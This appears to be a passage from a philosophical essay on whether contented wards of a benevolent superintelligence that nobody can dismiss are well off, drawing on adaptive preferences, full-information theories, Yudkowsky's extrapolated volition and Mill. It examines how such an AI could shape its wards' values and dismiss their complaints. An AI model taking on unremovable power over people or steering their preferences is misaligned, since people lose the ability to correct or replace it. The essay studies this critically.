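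We aren't told that the carer in Ruth's town did this. A carer could also teach its wards the whole history of self-government and the best arguments against itself, and if Ruth still did not mind, Douglass's remark would not apply to her. She did think over what the visitor told her before she disagreed. The remark is also one man's generalisation about slavery, where people had a great deal to be discontented about once they started thinking. Thinking hard about a comfortable life might disturb people less. But we can learn little from Ruth's contentment until we know what she has had the chance to think about.

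### Women who put up with it

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in India who seemed to accept bad conditions. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not think of herself as having rights that he was violating. Jayamma spent most of her life carrying bricks at a kiln, where men could move up to better-paid work and women could not, and she apparently saw this as the way things were. In a desert area near Mahabubnagar, women who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water did not think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme encouraged them to talk about their situation, they became much less content and began to demand clean water and other services.

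Nussbaum concludes that no theory of justice can rest on people's existing preferences alone. A theory that treats all preferences alike cannot criticise an unjust institution that its victims have come to accept. The problem is worst when a society is choosing its basic principles, because those principles determine what people can expect and so what they will learn to want. She instead judges by a list of things that people should be able to do and be. Sen had similar doubts about utility as a measure.

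The philosopher H. E. Baber replied in 2007 that Nussbaum had misdescribed these women, who are making the best of a bad situation and would choose something else if they had other options and knew about them. Vasanti had few places to go and may well have preferred staying with her violent husband to being destitute, but she did not prefer him to a gentle one. So a theory on which people do well when they get what they prefer already implies that she is badly off, because she is not living the life she would rather live.

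Baber also considers people who have really acquired a taste for conditions that others think are bad. She argues that they are usually better off satisfying those tastes than not, and that if they are still badly off, it is because they cannot get things that they too would regard as better. So a preference utilitarian has good reason to support reform and does not need Nussbaum's list.

Baber's reading fits these cases well. Vasanti already thought that the beatings were bad, and the women near Mahabubnagar asked for clean water once they saw that they might get it. The reading also fits Breakey's account of many of Elster's examples, in which people come to dislike something they cannot have but still want it underneath, and admit this once it becomes available. Elster's fox, for example, would eat the grapes if it could reach them. But the reply depends on claims about what people would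 choose in circumstances they have never been in, and these are harder to check when nobody has offered them anything.

### If the ward said no

If someone offers Ruth self-rule in the form of a house in a poor and violent country that holds elections, she will refuse, but this shows only that she prefers a safe town to a dangerous one. We learn equally little from Vasanti's staying with her husband. To find out whether Ruth wants self-rule, we have to offer it while keeping everything else the same. The carer will go on advising the town, the doctors will be as good as before, and the only change is that the townspeople can overrule or dismiss the carer.

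Ruth might accept. Someone who doesn't mind going without something may still prefer to have it, just as a guest who doesn't mind sleeping on the sofa may still take the spare bed if it is free. If Ruth would accept, Baber's reply works for her as well as for Vasanti. Ruth's bargain is much better than Vasanti's, but it is still not the one she would choose, and a preference theorist can say that the carer is withholding something she would like to have.

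Ruth might also refuse. If she does so because she thinks her neighbours would use the power badly, she is objecting to the likely results and might accept if convinced that they would use it well. But suppose she would refuse even then, because she likes her evenings free, finds public business dull and wants the carer to have the last word. Baber's first argument no longer applies, because there is no better option that Ruth would take if she could. Baber's second argument supports the welfarist, since a person who has acquired a taste for being looked after is probably better off when somebody looks after her. This doesn't count against Baber, who was defending preference theories, not criticising wardship. But it means that nothing is wrong in Ruth's case according to Baber's explanation of what is wrong in Nussbaum's cases.

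A preference theorist uneasy about this could say that Ruth does not know enough to refuse self-rule. Baber's women are badly off judged by what they would choose if they knew their options, and Ruth has only heard about self-rule in a school the carer ran. She is like the farm labourer who does not want to move to the city. If she tried self-rule for five years, she might love it, or she might hate the meetings and want the carer back.

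Actually giving Ruth the choice would change her situation. If the town could take control whenever it liked, its people would no longer be wards, because they could dismiss the carer and would have decided to keep it. Their wish to keep it could not be sour grapes by Elster's reasoning, provided that they knew they were free to do otherwise. This hardly applies to Ruth as she is now, because her refusal is a guess about what she would do. If the offer lapsed after a week, her refusal would work like a precommitment, and it would also bind her grandchildren without their being asked.

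## Asking what wards would want if fully informed

Ruth has never governed herself, so her refusal of self-rule rests on a guess about what that life would be like. A welfarist who admits this can ask instead what she would want for herself if she knew the facts and thought clearly about them. People who judge lives by preferences need this correction in ordinary cases too. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that however thirsty he was, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison. He would also be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

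What a person would want for herself after such improvements is her idealised preference. Philosophers call theories that rest on it full-information accounts of well-being, and most of them come close to this formula:

X is good for A to the degree that A, fully informed and rational, would want X for A as A actually is.

X can be a drink, a job or a whole way of living, so it can also be making the final decisions on the larger matters in one's life. "To the degree" allows comparisons, since A may want one life more than another. "Fully informed" covers more than A could learn from a book. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of choosing between two films, where A needs to know all about both and also how each would affect her. "Rational" means only that A reasons without mistakes and chooses suitable means to her ends. If it also meant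 having sensible ends, somebody would have to decide which ends are sensible, and the answer would no longer be up to A.

The last few words of the formula address a problem that Shemmer illustrates with an uneducated labourer. The labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. How that self wants to spend his own evenings has little to do with what would be good for the labourer, so the formula refers to what the informed self would want for the labourer.

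The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2005 that anyone who thinks our wishes make things good for us has no justification for improving those wishes first. We change the batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a watch with flat batteries could not be wrong. Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information corrects a person's picture of an option and leaves it to her whether to want it. Someone comparing ice creams should clean her palate between flavours so that she tastes each one accurately, and whoever arranges the tasting can set it up this way without knowing which flavour she will prefer. If a wish would vanish once she knew what the thing was like, Sobel thinks it was hardly a wish for that thing at all.

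Ruth's dislike of councils may be of this kind. If she pictures them as the quarrelsome bodies in the stories she heard at school, she is rejecting that idea of them rather than councils as they really are.

### Three versions

In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person test a desire by repeatedly confronting it with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process. Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy, though it involves no therapist, and he wanted the facts alone to affect the desire, without the influence of anyone's prestige, praise or rewards. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells one of Brandt's examples, in which a Harvard professor is offered a job in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor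 to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

The welfarist's argument uses Peter Railton's requirement that a person's good must engage him. Railton also replaced the treated person with an adviser, who is the person himself but "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances and free of errors in reasoning. On his account, a person's good is whatever this adviser would want him to want in his actual situation. The formula above is closest to this version.

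Richard Arneson wanted a measure of welfare that a state could use without taking sides between views of the good life. Voorhoeve explains in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that Arneson counts the preferences a person would have on her own behalf after deliberating calmly for as long as necessary, with all the relevant information and without mistakes. Arneson compares the good on this view to an empty basket that each person fills with what she values after reflection.

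### Ruth's month of evenings

Suppose Ruth could spend her evenings for a month in a town exactly like hers, except that the residents can overrule the carer or dismiss it. While she is there, it feels entirely real. She sits through meetings in a cold hall, loses an argument about the school, and wins one about a road, which later floods. One evening the carer recommends that she and her husband move to another town, but she refuses and they stay.

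To apply Brandt's version, we look at what happens to Ruth's old preference for the managed life. If she is thrilled to be able to refuse in the first week, but by the end of the month is sick of meetings and would gladly go back, the preference has survived. On this view, it is therefore rational, and the managed life is better for her. After a week the result would have been different, so somebody has to decide how many evenings are enough. They also have to decide whether Ruth's boredom is a response to the facts or just an effect of repetition. The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a related criticism in her chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She argues that Brandt confuses conditioning, in which exposure changes a desire, with deliberation, in which a person works out whether the desire makes sense. His procedure may therefore pick out healthy desires, which need not be rational.

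On Railton's version, the adviser is a Ruth who knows both lives thoroughly. She may have come to love public business and want to stand for the council herself. She can still see that the actual Ruth would hate being a councillor, and want for her only the power to refuse when the carer tells her to move. That power is then good for Ruth, although she does not want it now. But it is unclear how the adviser should get from her own tastes to her wishes for Ruth. Shemmer compares her with a man who wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often. His wish is about the neighbour, but we cannot learn from it what is good for the neighbour. If we require the adviser to be benevolent, we require her to want what is good for Ruth, which is what we were hoping to learn from her.

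In Arneson's version, Ruth thinks the month over herself, for as long as she likes. Perhaps she decides she would like the town to have a vote, mostly because Tom once wanted it badly and because nobody will ever ask her grandchildren. Arneson counts only the preferences she has on her own behalf, so he would ignore these reasons. She might be better off as a ward and still prefer, all things considered, that nobody be one. This conclusion requires separating Ruth's interests from her concern for other people, and Sobel admits that philosophers have found it hard to say which of a person's wishes bear on her own well-being.

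### One judge for many lives

Ruth's month is a mild test, because a fully informed person would strictly have to know what every life open to her would be like. Sobel called this approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), fifteen years before he defended idealisation against Enoch. One of his examples is a person who tries to learn what each of her possible first kisses would be like. After experiencing several of them, she can no longer experience the next one as she would have if she had never kissed anybody.

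The same difficulty arises with whole lives. If the adviser lives them one after another, memories of the earlier ones affect how she experiences the later ones. If she loses her memory before each new life, she experiences it properly, but each life may lead her to judge the others differently, and we then need a way to combine her judgements.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that some choices change the person who makes them, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream. Eating licorice does not change anyone's tastes, but a person who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity to them is deciding whether to have certain sensibilities at all. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives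 would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring either. Wardship might be a choice of this kind. A woman who has spent thirty years ready to fight the carer over the school can remember not minding who ran it, but she probably cannot go back to not minding.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options, when it could instead mean knowing everything one is capable of knowing. The blogger Gwern, in a forum post called *Against utilitarianism*, rejects Sobel's assumption that the judge must never err, because a fallible judge can also work with incomplete information. Gwern also describes a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who argues that someone can assess a life without taking the point of view of the person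 living it. One commenter on the post suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person.

These replies are probably good enough for Ruth's case, where she has to compare two towns that differ in a single respect. But some of them weaken the welfarist's position. If the lives are incomparable, he cannot claim that she does better as a ward. And what Ruth is capable of knowing depends partly on her education, which the carer chose. By Norlin's looser standard, a ward could count as fully informed even if her schooling had left her unable to follow an argument about government.

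### Two accurate descriptions

Velleman objects to Brandt that we can present the same facts in words, pictures or figures, which do not all move us equally, and that the phrase "as vividly as possible" does not determine which presentation is right. A film about one town meeting and the complete minutes of fifty might both be accurate and leave Ruth with opposite wishes.

If, as Sobel holds, the point of idealising is for Ruth to know what self-rule would be like, then a film that leaves out the tedium and minutes that leave out how it feels to win are both bad presentations. Something like the month of evenings is better than either. The organiser would still have to choose how to present self-rule, but an honest one could keep the effect of those choices small.

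This helps much less with the one thing that makes Ruth a ward, which is that nobody can dismiss her carer. On most days, living under such a carer feels exactly like living under one that the town could dismiss but never does. So no forecast of the experience will help her choose between them, and we have to describe the difference in words. We could tell her that someone reliable makes the final decisions, or that nobody could stop the carer if it changed. Both statements are true, but the first would probably reassure her and the second might keep her awake at night.

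### Advice from a stranger

The more we improve Ruth, the less clear it is that the improved Ruth's wishes represent her own. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim, in an earlier article, that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Violins may matter so much to Ruth partly because her life has room for only one craft. An adviser who had lived a thousand lives might enjoy them only as a hobby.

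Rosati thinks a person may not care what a fully informed version of herself would want for her. That version needs emotional capacities the person may lack, since nobody can grasp how a blunt remark hurts a friend without some empathy. A person with no empathy may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would like her to.

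Shemmer describes an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permitted but did not require, and who now wants his actual self to follow him. To handle such cases, Shemmer lets the informed adviser recommend only what she could justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person reasonably trusts. A man about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin can accept the advice not to, since he already wants to stay alive and can in principle check what is in the glass. But an adviser who recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who has only ever eaten chocolate cannot justify it in the same way, because she can appeal only to her own enjoyment of it. Shemmer concludes that an adviser under this restriction would miss much of what we ordinarily think is good for people.

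In Ruth's case the restriction would favour the carer. The adviser could tell her that a council would get the choir a better rehearsal room, but could not recommend self-rule for its own sake. Nearly everything would again depend on Ruth's present wishes, even though their origin was in doubt.

Sobel does not think that advice from an informed self must feel alien. People don't feel alienated from a good just because they did not know they would like it, and travellers happily ask local people which restaurants are worth visiting. Beaulieu replies to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by treating a person's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of her present motivation. If Ruth admires people who stand up for themselves, then an adviser who recommends self-rule appeals to something she already cares about. This seems right, but it depends on her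 having such an ideal, which a child brought up on different stories might lack.

### Who does the calculation

People choosing a career try to imagine being better informed, with some help from friends and books. Working out what someone would want if fully informed is much harder, because it means predicting how their wishes would change under conditions nobody has experienced. In Ruth's town, only the carer could make that prediction.

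Suppose Ruth receives a letter saying that her fully informed self would want her to leave things as they are. Shemmer imagines a similar message and calls it suspicious. To act on it, Ruth would have to believe that the person whose wishes it conveys really is her, is informed and rational, and has good grounds for those wishes. Ruth cannot check any of this, and the carer wrote the letter.

A welfarist can reply that what is good for Ruth is a separate question from how anyone finds out, just as a patient's liver is healthy or diseased even if only one doctor can read the scan. The carer is also assumed to be benevolent and much better at such predictions than anybody else. All of this may be true, and the formula may still be the right account of Ruth's good. But the welfarist brought in idealised preferences to meet doubts about relying on the contentment of people whom the carer had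 raised. If the answer comes from the carer, the doubters have to trust the carer about whether they should trust it. Their trust might be misplaced even if the carer were honest, because a carer that has always valued calm might sincerely think that the calmest description of the town was the most accurate.

Appeals to what wards would want if fully informed can also be used against wards who complain. When Tom campaigned for a council at the age of twenty, the carer could have told him that a better-informed Tom would not want one, and he could not have shown otherwise. The welfarist adopted this test because Ruth's saying she doesn't mind might be weak evidence that her care is acceptable, but the carer could use the same test to dismiss Tom's complaint entirely.

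The ice cream tasting suggests a partial safeguard. The townspeople could decide what to show each ward, and for how long, before anyone knew the results. They might also decide that a prediction about someone's informed wishes can never override what that person says now. This second rule would sometimes protect a foolish complaint. Both rules would need somebody to enforce them against the carer, which wards by definition cannot do.

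### Extrapolating everyone at once

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal of this kind for the whole of humanity. He wanted to choose a goal for the first superintelligence without having its programmers write in their own values. He proposed that the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, and should act on these wishes where they agree.

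Yudkowsky imagines people who are better informed and whose characters are also closer to the ones they wish they had. This may make the improved self less alien to them, at least if they have wishes about what they are like.

Gwern notes that Yudkowsky's proposal resembles full-information accounts and thinks that criticisms of them may apply to it as well. A commenter on his post reads Yudkowsky as consulting improved versions of people to find out which ethical theory to use, whereas theorists like Railton hold that a person's good consists in what her improved self would want for her. This difference probably makes Rosati's and Sobel's objections less damaging to Yudkowsky. A definition of a person's good fails if it gives two answers, but a machine can leave a matter alone when improved people disagree about it. Velleman's objection still applies, since "knew more" does not specify how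 the machine should present the new information to people.

Yudkowsky does not assume that people will become wards. He meant the extrapolation as a starting point, and it could lead to a very different arrangement. Informed people might want a machine that prevents disasters and otherwise leaves them alone, or they might want a carer like Ruth's. In both cases people would learn the result from the machine and could not easily check it, because they would need to know much of what the informed people know.

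### Before the care or after it

An extrapolation has to start from somebody's actual wishes. Engineers who ran Yudkowsky's process before any superintelligence had taken charge would start from the wishes of people who had never had such a carer, whereas Ruth's carer, if it ran the process on her town today, would start from the wishes of people it had raised.

Voorhoeve shows that the preferences a person starts with can matter even when everyone is fully informed. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school, which would give him a banker's values and lead to a successful career. Voorhoeve scores each outcome from 0, the worst for Paul, to 1, the best. A score of 0.8 means that Paul would be indifferent between that outcome and an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome with a 20 per cent chance of the worst. By his artist's preferences, life as a struggling artist scores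 0.8 and life as a successful banker, banker's values included, scores 0.3. By the banker's preferences he would acquire, the banker's life scores 1. Both sets are preferences he would have after ideal deliberation, so more information would not remove the disagreement.

If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, business school raises his score from 0.8 to 1, although he would refuse it now, and his concern about what sort of person he becomes counts for nothing. If we judge every life by his present preferences, we have to tell the happy banker that he is doing badly by standards he no longer holds. Averaging the two sets of preferences, weighted by how long he held each, also has odd results. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, evening classes in art appreciation might count as improving his life even though he saw no value in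 them.

If a carer judged its wards' lives by the preferences they end up with, it could meet its own standard by turning people who want self-rule into people who are glad to be rid of it. This is a reason to judge Tom's life by what he wanted at twenty. Voorhoeve limits the discussion to innocent changes, such as those that come from friends or the passage of time, but allows that earlier preferences may set the standard if coercion or an unduly limiting environment produced the later ones. Tom lost interest in councils after the carer had refused him one. So whether we should start from his wishes at twenty or at fifty depends on whether a town where nobody can get a council is unduly limiting, and the young Tom and the carer would have disagreed about that.

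Ruth has no wishes from before the care. We could start from the wishes of the town's founders, but then people who died before she was born would decide what is good for her. We could also start from the wishes she would have had growing up in a self-governing town, but that upbringing would have shaped her too, and we would need a reason to prefer its results. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who knows that if he marries he will prefer being single, and that if he stays single he will prefer being married. He cannot use his preferences to decide which is better, because they change with the choice. Ruth may have the opposite problem, since she might prefer whichever kind of town she grew up in, and both kinds would then pass the test.

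Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should rest on a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise. The list would include health, leisure, success in one's main endeavours, and whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have. Ruth has most of these, but the carer can change what she values and she cannot stop it.

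## Mill's satisfied pig and the judges who know both lives

Full-information accounts rely on an imaginary version of Ruth who knows every life open to her. More than a century earlier, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed asking real people who had tried both of the lives being compared. He was answering critics who called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs, because they thought that if only pleasure is worth having for its own sake, a well-fed pig lives as well as anybody.

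Mill keeps the premise in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he holds that only pleasure and freedom from pain are desirable as ends, and that actions are right so far as they tend to produce happiness. So he is a welfarist and cannot object to Ruth's town on the ground that freedom matters regardless of how well people fare. He has to argue that contented wards may be worse off than they think, so his dispute is with other welfarists.

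### Happiness and content

Mill says that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and he gives a test for quality. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not trade it for any amount of the other that they were able to enjoy, it is so much better in quality that amount hardly matters.

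Mill thinks we already know that people who have experienced both kinds of life, and can enjoy both equally, prefer the one that uses their higher faculties, such as intellect and imagination. Few of them would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have, and no intelligent person would choose to be a fool, even if convinced that fools are more satisfied with their lot. Mill considers explaining this preference by motives including pride, the love of independence and the love of power, but he prefers to call it a sense of dignity. He says everyone has this sense in some form, and when it is strong, it is so large a part of people's happiness that they cannot want anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment.

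Mill argues that anyone who thinks people sacrifice happiness by choosing a life that uses their higher faculties has confused happiness with contentment. A creature that can enjoy very little is easy to satisfy completely, while one that can enjoy a great deal will find any happiness it gets imperfect but may still be much happier. He concludes that it is "better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied", and better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a contented fool. If the pig and the fool disagree, he adds, it is because they know only their own side of the question.

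Welfarists who follow Bentham can treat Ruth's pleasant days as most of what they need to know about her. Those who follow Mill need to know much more, because her contentment may show only that her capacities for enjoyment are limited enough for the carer to satisfy.

### What the carer leaves her to do

Ruth is not like Mill's pig, though. She restores violins, sings, loves her husband and could read philosophy every evening if she liked. If Mill's contrast is between people who use their higher faculties and creatures that don't, she belongs with Socrates, and she has the advantage of being satisfied.

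Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) suggests which faculties Ruth might not be using. Mill argues there that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these faculties, like muscles, grow only with use. He says that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, gather what he needs for a decision, decide, and stick to it. Mill admits that a person could do none of this and still be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way", which is a fair description of Ruth. He then asks what such a person's comparative worth as a human being would be.

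Worth as a human being sounds different from welfare, and a welfarist could answer that Ruth may be less admirable than a self-governing woman without being worse off. But Mill calls individuality one of the elements of well-being in his chapter title, so he evidently thought she would be worse off too. He also says that people use these faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. Ruth decides a good deal, but she lacks practice with the larger decisions. For example, the carer had already weighed the reasons when it judged that she should move.

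Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), discusses a ruler who is even more like the carer. People often said that despotism would be the best form of government if only one could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants for the sake of argument that the despot governs excellently, though he points out that no king could supervise every branch of government in a day of twenty-four hours, as a superintelligence probably could. He objects to what would become of the people. He thinks few of them will think hard about something when their thinking can have no practical effect. They will know about public affairs only as people know about a trade whose tools they have never handled. Their sympathies will shrink too, because people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. They will still manage their own households, a few will pursue science, and the rest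 will turn to comfort and the amusements of private life, which may include Ruth's choir.

Mill's argument is less damaging to Ruth's town than it seems, because citizens of large democracies do not govern very much either. Most vote every few years and leave the rest to officials. They do decide where to live and how to school their children, which Ruth's neighbours do not, but the difference in mental exercise may be modest. A town that could dismiss its carer might also follow its advice on everything, and its people would then think no harder than Ruth does. So Mill's argument is mainly about how many decisions people leave to others, and only indirectly about whether they could take those decisions back. A carer that accepted it might give its wards difficult decisions to make and keep the power to overrule them.

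Mill considers a despot who does roughly this, allowing a free press and elected councils while holding the final power. He thinks this arrangement cannot last. Sooner or later public opinion will oppose the ruler, who must then give way and become a constitutional king, suppress the opposition, or live in a permanent conflict that he will eventually lose. A king would lose because he depends on his subjects, but a superintelligence could go on refusing politely, as it refused Tom, because it does not depend on the people in its care.

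Mill also predicts that a real education will sooner or later make people claim control of their own actions. If he is right, it would be surprising if a well-educated town never asked for that control, and Ruth's contentment would be a sign that something was missing from her schooling. But his only example is the eighteenth-century French philosophers, whom the Jesuits had taught, and some well-educated people have always been glad to leave politics to others.

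Even if Ruth's mind is as active as anyone's, she may lack something else that matters. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) also describes a result machine, which brings about in the world whatever result a person would have produced. The results are real, but Nozick still finds the machine disturbing because such machines live our lives for us. If the carer builds exactly the road that Ruth's neighbours would have voted for, it does for the town what the result machine does for one person.

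### Who can judge

Mill's test fits wardship better than it fits pigs, because some people could know both self-rule and life under a carer, while no human judge has been a pig. Suppose Ruth's grandmother, Edith, sat on the town council for ten years before the carer took over, then lived under it for thirty, and someone asks her which life she prefers.

We must set Edith's answer aside if she prefers the council because she thinks people have a duty to govern themselves, since Mill excludes feelings of moral obligation. If she welcomed the carer because her street was dangerous, her preference would be evidence about misery and little about self-rule, since Mill allows that people in extreme misery would exchange their lot for almost any other. Edith has also never known a self-governing town as safe and rich as the one the carer runs, so she has to imagine one to judge self-rule separately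 from safety and wealth.

She must also still be able to enjoy both lives, and this condition causes the most trouble. Mill knows that many people start out with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and end up lazy and selfish. He thinks they lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they turned to the lower ones, rather than choosing the lower over the higher. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant", which dies from mere lack of nourishment as well as from hostile treatment. In most young people it dies quickly if their work and company do not keep it in use. They then turn to inferior pleasures because those are the only ones they can get or still enjoy.

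So if Edith says at eighty that she doesn't miss the council, Mill can reply that thirty years of being looked after have destroyed her capacity to enjoy it, and if she says she does miss it, he can accept her as a competent judge. Hardly anyone could then give evidence against him. He comes close to admitting this when he doubts that anyone who remained equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly preferred the lower. A fair test would check Edith's capacity without relying on her answer. We might see whether she still enjoys following an argument about the drains at supper. If she does, and would still rather have the carer deal with them, Mill ought to count her preference as evidence against him.

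Ruth does not qualify as a judge, because she knows only the managed life. Neither does Tom, who campaigned for a council but never sat on one. The visitor who told Ruth that her life was going badly may not qualify either, because he may never have lived under a carer.

Childhood tells us little about wardship for adults, even though every adult has been through it and few might want to go back, because a child has a child's wishes and abilities. Mill exempts children from his principle of liberty, along with others who still need people to take care of them, and a welfarist may say that everybody is in that position next to a superintelligence. Mill even accepted despotism over peoples he called barbarians, but only if it aimed at improving them and succeeded, and Ruth's carer has no plan to make the town able to manage without it.

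### When the judges die or disagree

Once Edith's generation is dead, nobody in the town knows both lives. If towns elsewhere still govern themselves, people who move between those towns and this one can serve as judges, but there will be none if a superintelligence runs every town. The superintelligence cannot replace these judges because it has never lived as a human under either arrangement, so at best it can predict what they would have said.

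Does it then stop being true that one life is better than the other? That depends on whether the judges' preference makes a pleasure better or only shows that it is. Some of Mill's phrases suggest that the preference makes the pleasure better, but he also says that it justifies us in ascribing superior quality, which sounds like evidence. He adds that we can settle questions of quantity, such as which of two pains is sharper, only by asking people who have felt both. Presumably one pain can be sharper than another even if nobody has felt both. By the same reasoning, Ruth may still be missing something good after the last person who could have told her has died.

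Edith could leave a diary, but Ruth, reading about cold halls and quarrels in a poorer town, could not easily tell what her grandmother had enjoyed about them. People who hand their affairs to a carer would therefore do well to ask the judges early, after the judges have lived under the carer long enough to know it but before they lose the taste for anything else. The answer would be useful in practice only if the people could still take the power back.

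The judges may also disagree, in which case Mill says the majority's verdict is final. Suppose sixty founders in a hundred preferred the council. That majority is well short of "all or almost all", so it would not show that self-rule is better in kind. It is also hard to see why the majority's preference should settle what is good for the other forty. In *On Liberty* Mill says that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense, his own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own. He points out that a man can't get a coat to fit unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and asks whether it is easier to fit him with a life. If Mill is right, the forty who prefer the carer should have it, and the sixty should have their council.

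A superintelligence might know Ruth well enough to choose a school, a house and a violin that suited her better than anything she would have picked. Mill's argument from the coat would then fail, and he would have to rely on his claim that a life is better for being the person's own, which Ruth's neighbours might find harder to accept.

### Haydn and the oyster

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a consistent hedonist cannot rank pleasures by quality. If Edith prefers the less pleasant of two lives, she must prefer it for something other than its pleasure. G. E. Moore made a similar objection in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that someone who says only colour is good can give no reason for preferring red to blue, since both are equally colours. So if Mill prefers one pleasure to another that is equally pleasant, he must think that something besides pleasure is good.

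Mill's defenders can reply that he needs only the claim that pleasures differ in kind. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller, writing on this passage, finds this entirely consistent with hedonism, since a book may give a person a kind of pleasure that it could never give a pig. Defenders can add that using one's judgement makes an experience more enjoyable in a way that its length and intensity do not capture. It is harder to defend the claim that no amount of a lower pleasure could make up for losing a higher one.

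Roger Crisp tests this claim with a story in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). An angel offers a soul waiting to be born a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life. The angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

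If only the length and intensity of pleasure count, and the oyster's pleasure has any positive value, a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. Most people find this very hard to accept. The main attraction of Mill's view is that he can refuse the angel's offer however long the oyster would live. But he then has to say that a single higher pleasure is worth more than any quantity of lower ones, which is hard to believe about a small pleasure such as finishing a crossword.

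A carer could make the angel's kind of offer. It might give Ruth a thousand healthy years as a ward where a self-governing town could give her eighty. If self-rule were a higher pleasure in Mill's strong sense, she should take the eighty. But her thousand years would hold music, friendship and skilled work, so she would be turning down something much more like Haydn's life than the oyster's. Haydn himself spent nearly thirty years in the service of the Esterházy princes, and his first contract forbade him to compose for anyone else without permission. This does not seem to have put his life on a level with the oyster's. (He was not a ward, since he could give notice.)

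If Sidgwick and Moore are right, Mill should say that exercising one's judgement is good for a person apart from any pleasure it brings. He would then hold an objective list theory of well-being, which is still a welfarist view. Ruth's contentment would still not show that she has everything on the list, so Sidgwick and Moore help the carer's defenders less than one might expect.

### Judges who like what they know

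Edith spent ten years learning how to win a vote, so she may enjoy councils because she has trained for them, as a pianist enjoys the piano. Critics of Mill suspect that his judges were educated people who mistook their training for insight. Mill could answer that any taste worth having takes some training, and that a trained judge knows what the untrained one is missing. But that does not explain how to tell insight from habit, and psychologists have found that habit is strong. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per cent took the chance to swap. In another study, two groups of electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, and the researchers labelled a different one as each group's current service. About 60 per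 cent of each group picked the one labelled as their own, and 6 per cent picked the other group's.

Philosophers have used Nozick's experience machine to study how much this habit affects judgements about whole lives. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person. Hedonists can instead attribute the refusal to people's attachment to the lives they already have.

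De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, separated the two explanations by reversing the choice. He told American undergraduates that they had been in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of the students who heard nothing about their real lives chose reality, compared with 13 per cent of those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Each group had only 24 students, and he did not ask any of them Nozick's original question.

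In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Daniel Weijers reports that 66 of 79 first-year students, or 84 per cent, preferred reality to Nozick's machine. Other students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent of roughly eighty students thought the machine would be best for Boris. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes 16 points of the 40-point shift to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving Boris equal time in both lives.

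According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine seemed to ignore the conditions he had set, for instance by worrying that it might not work.

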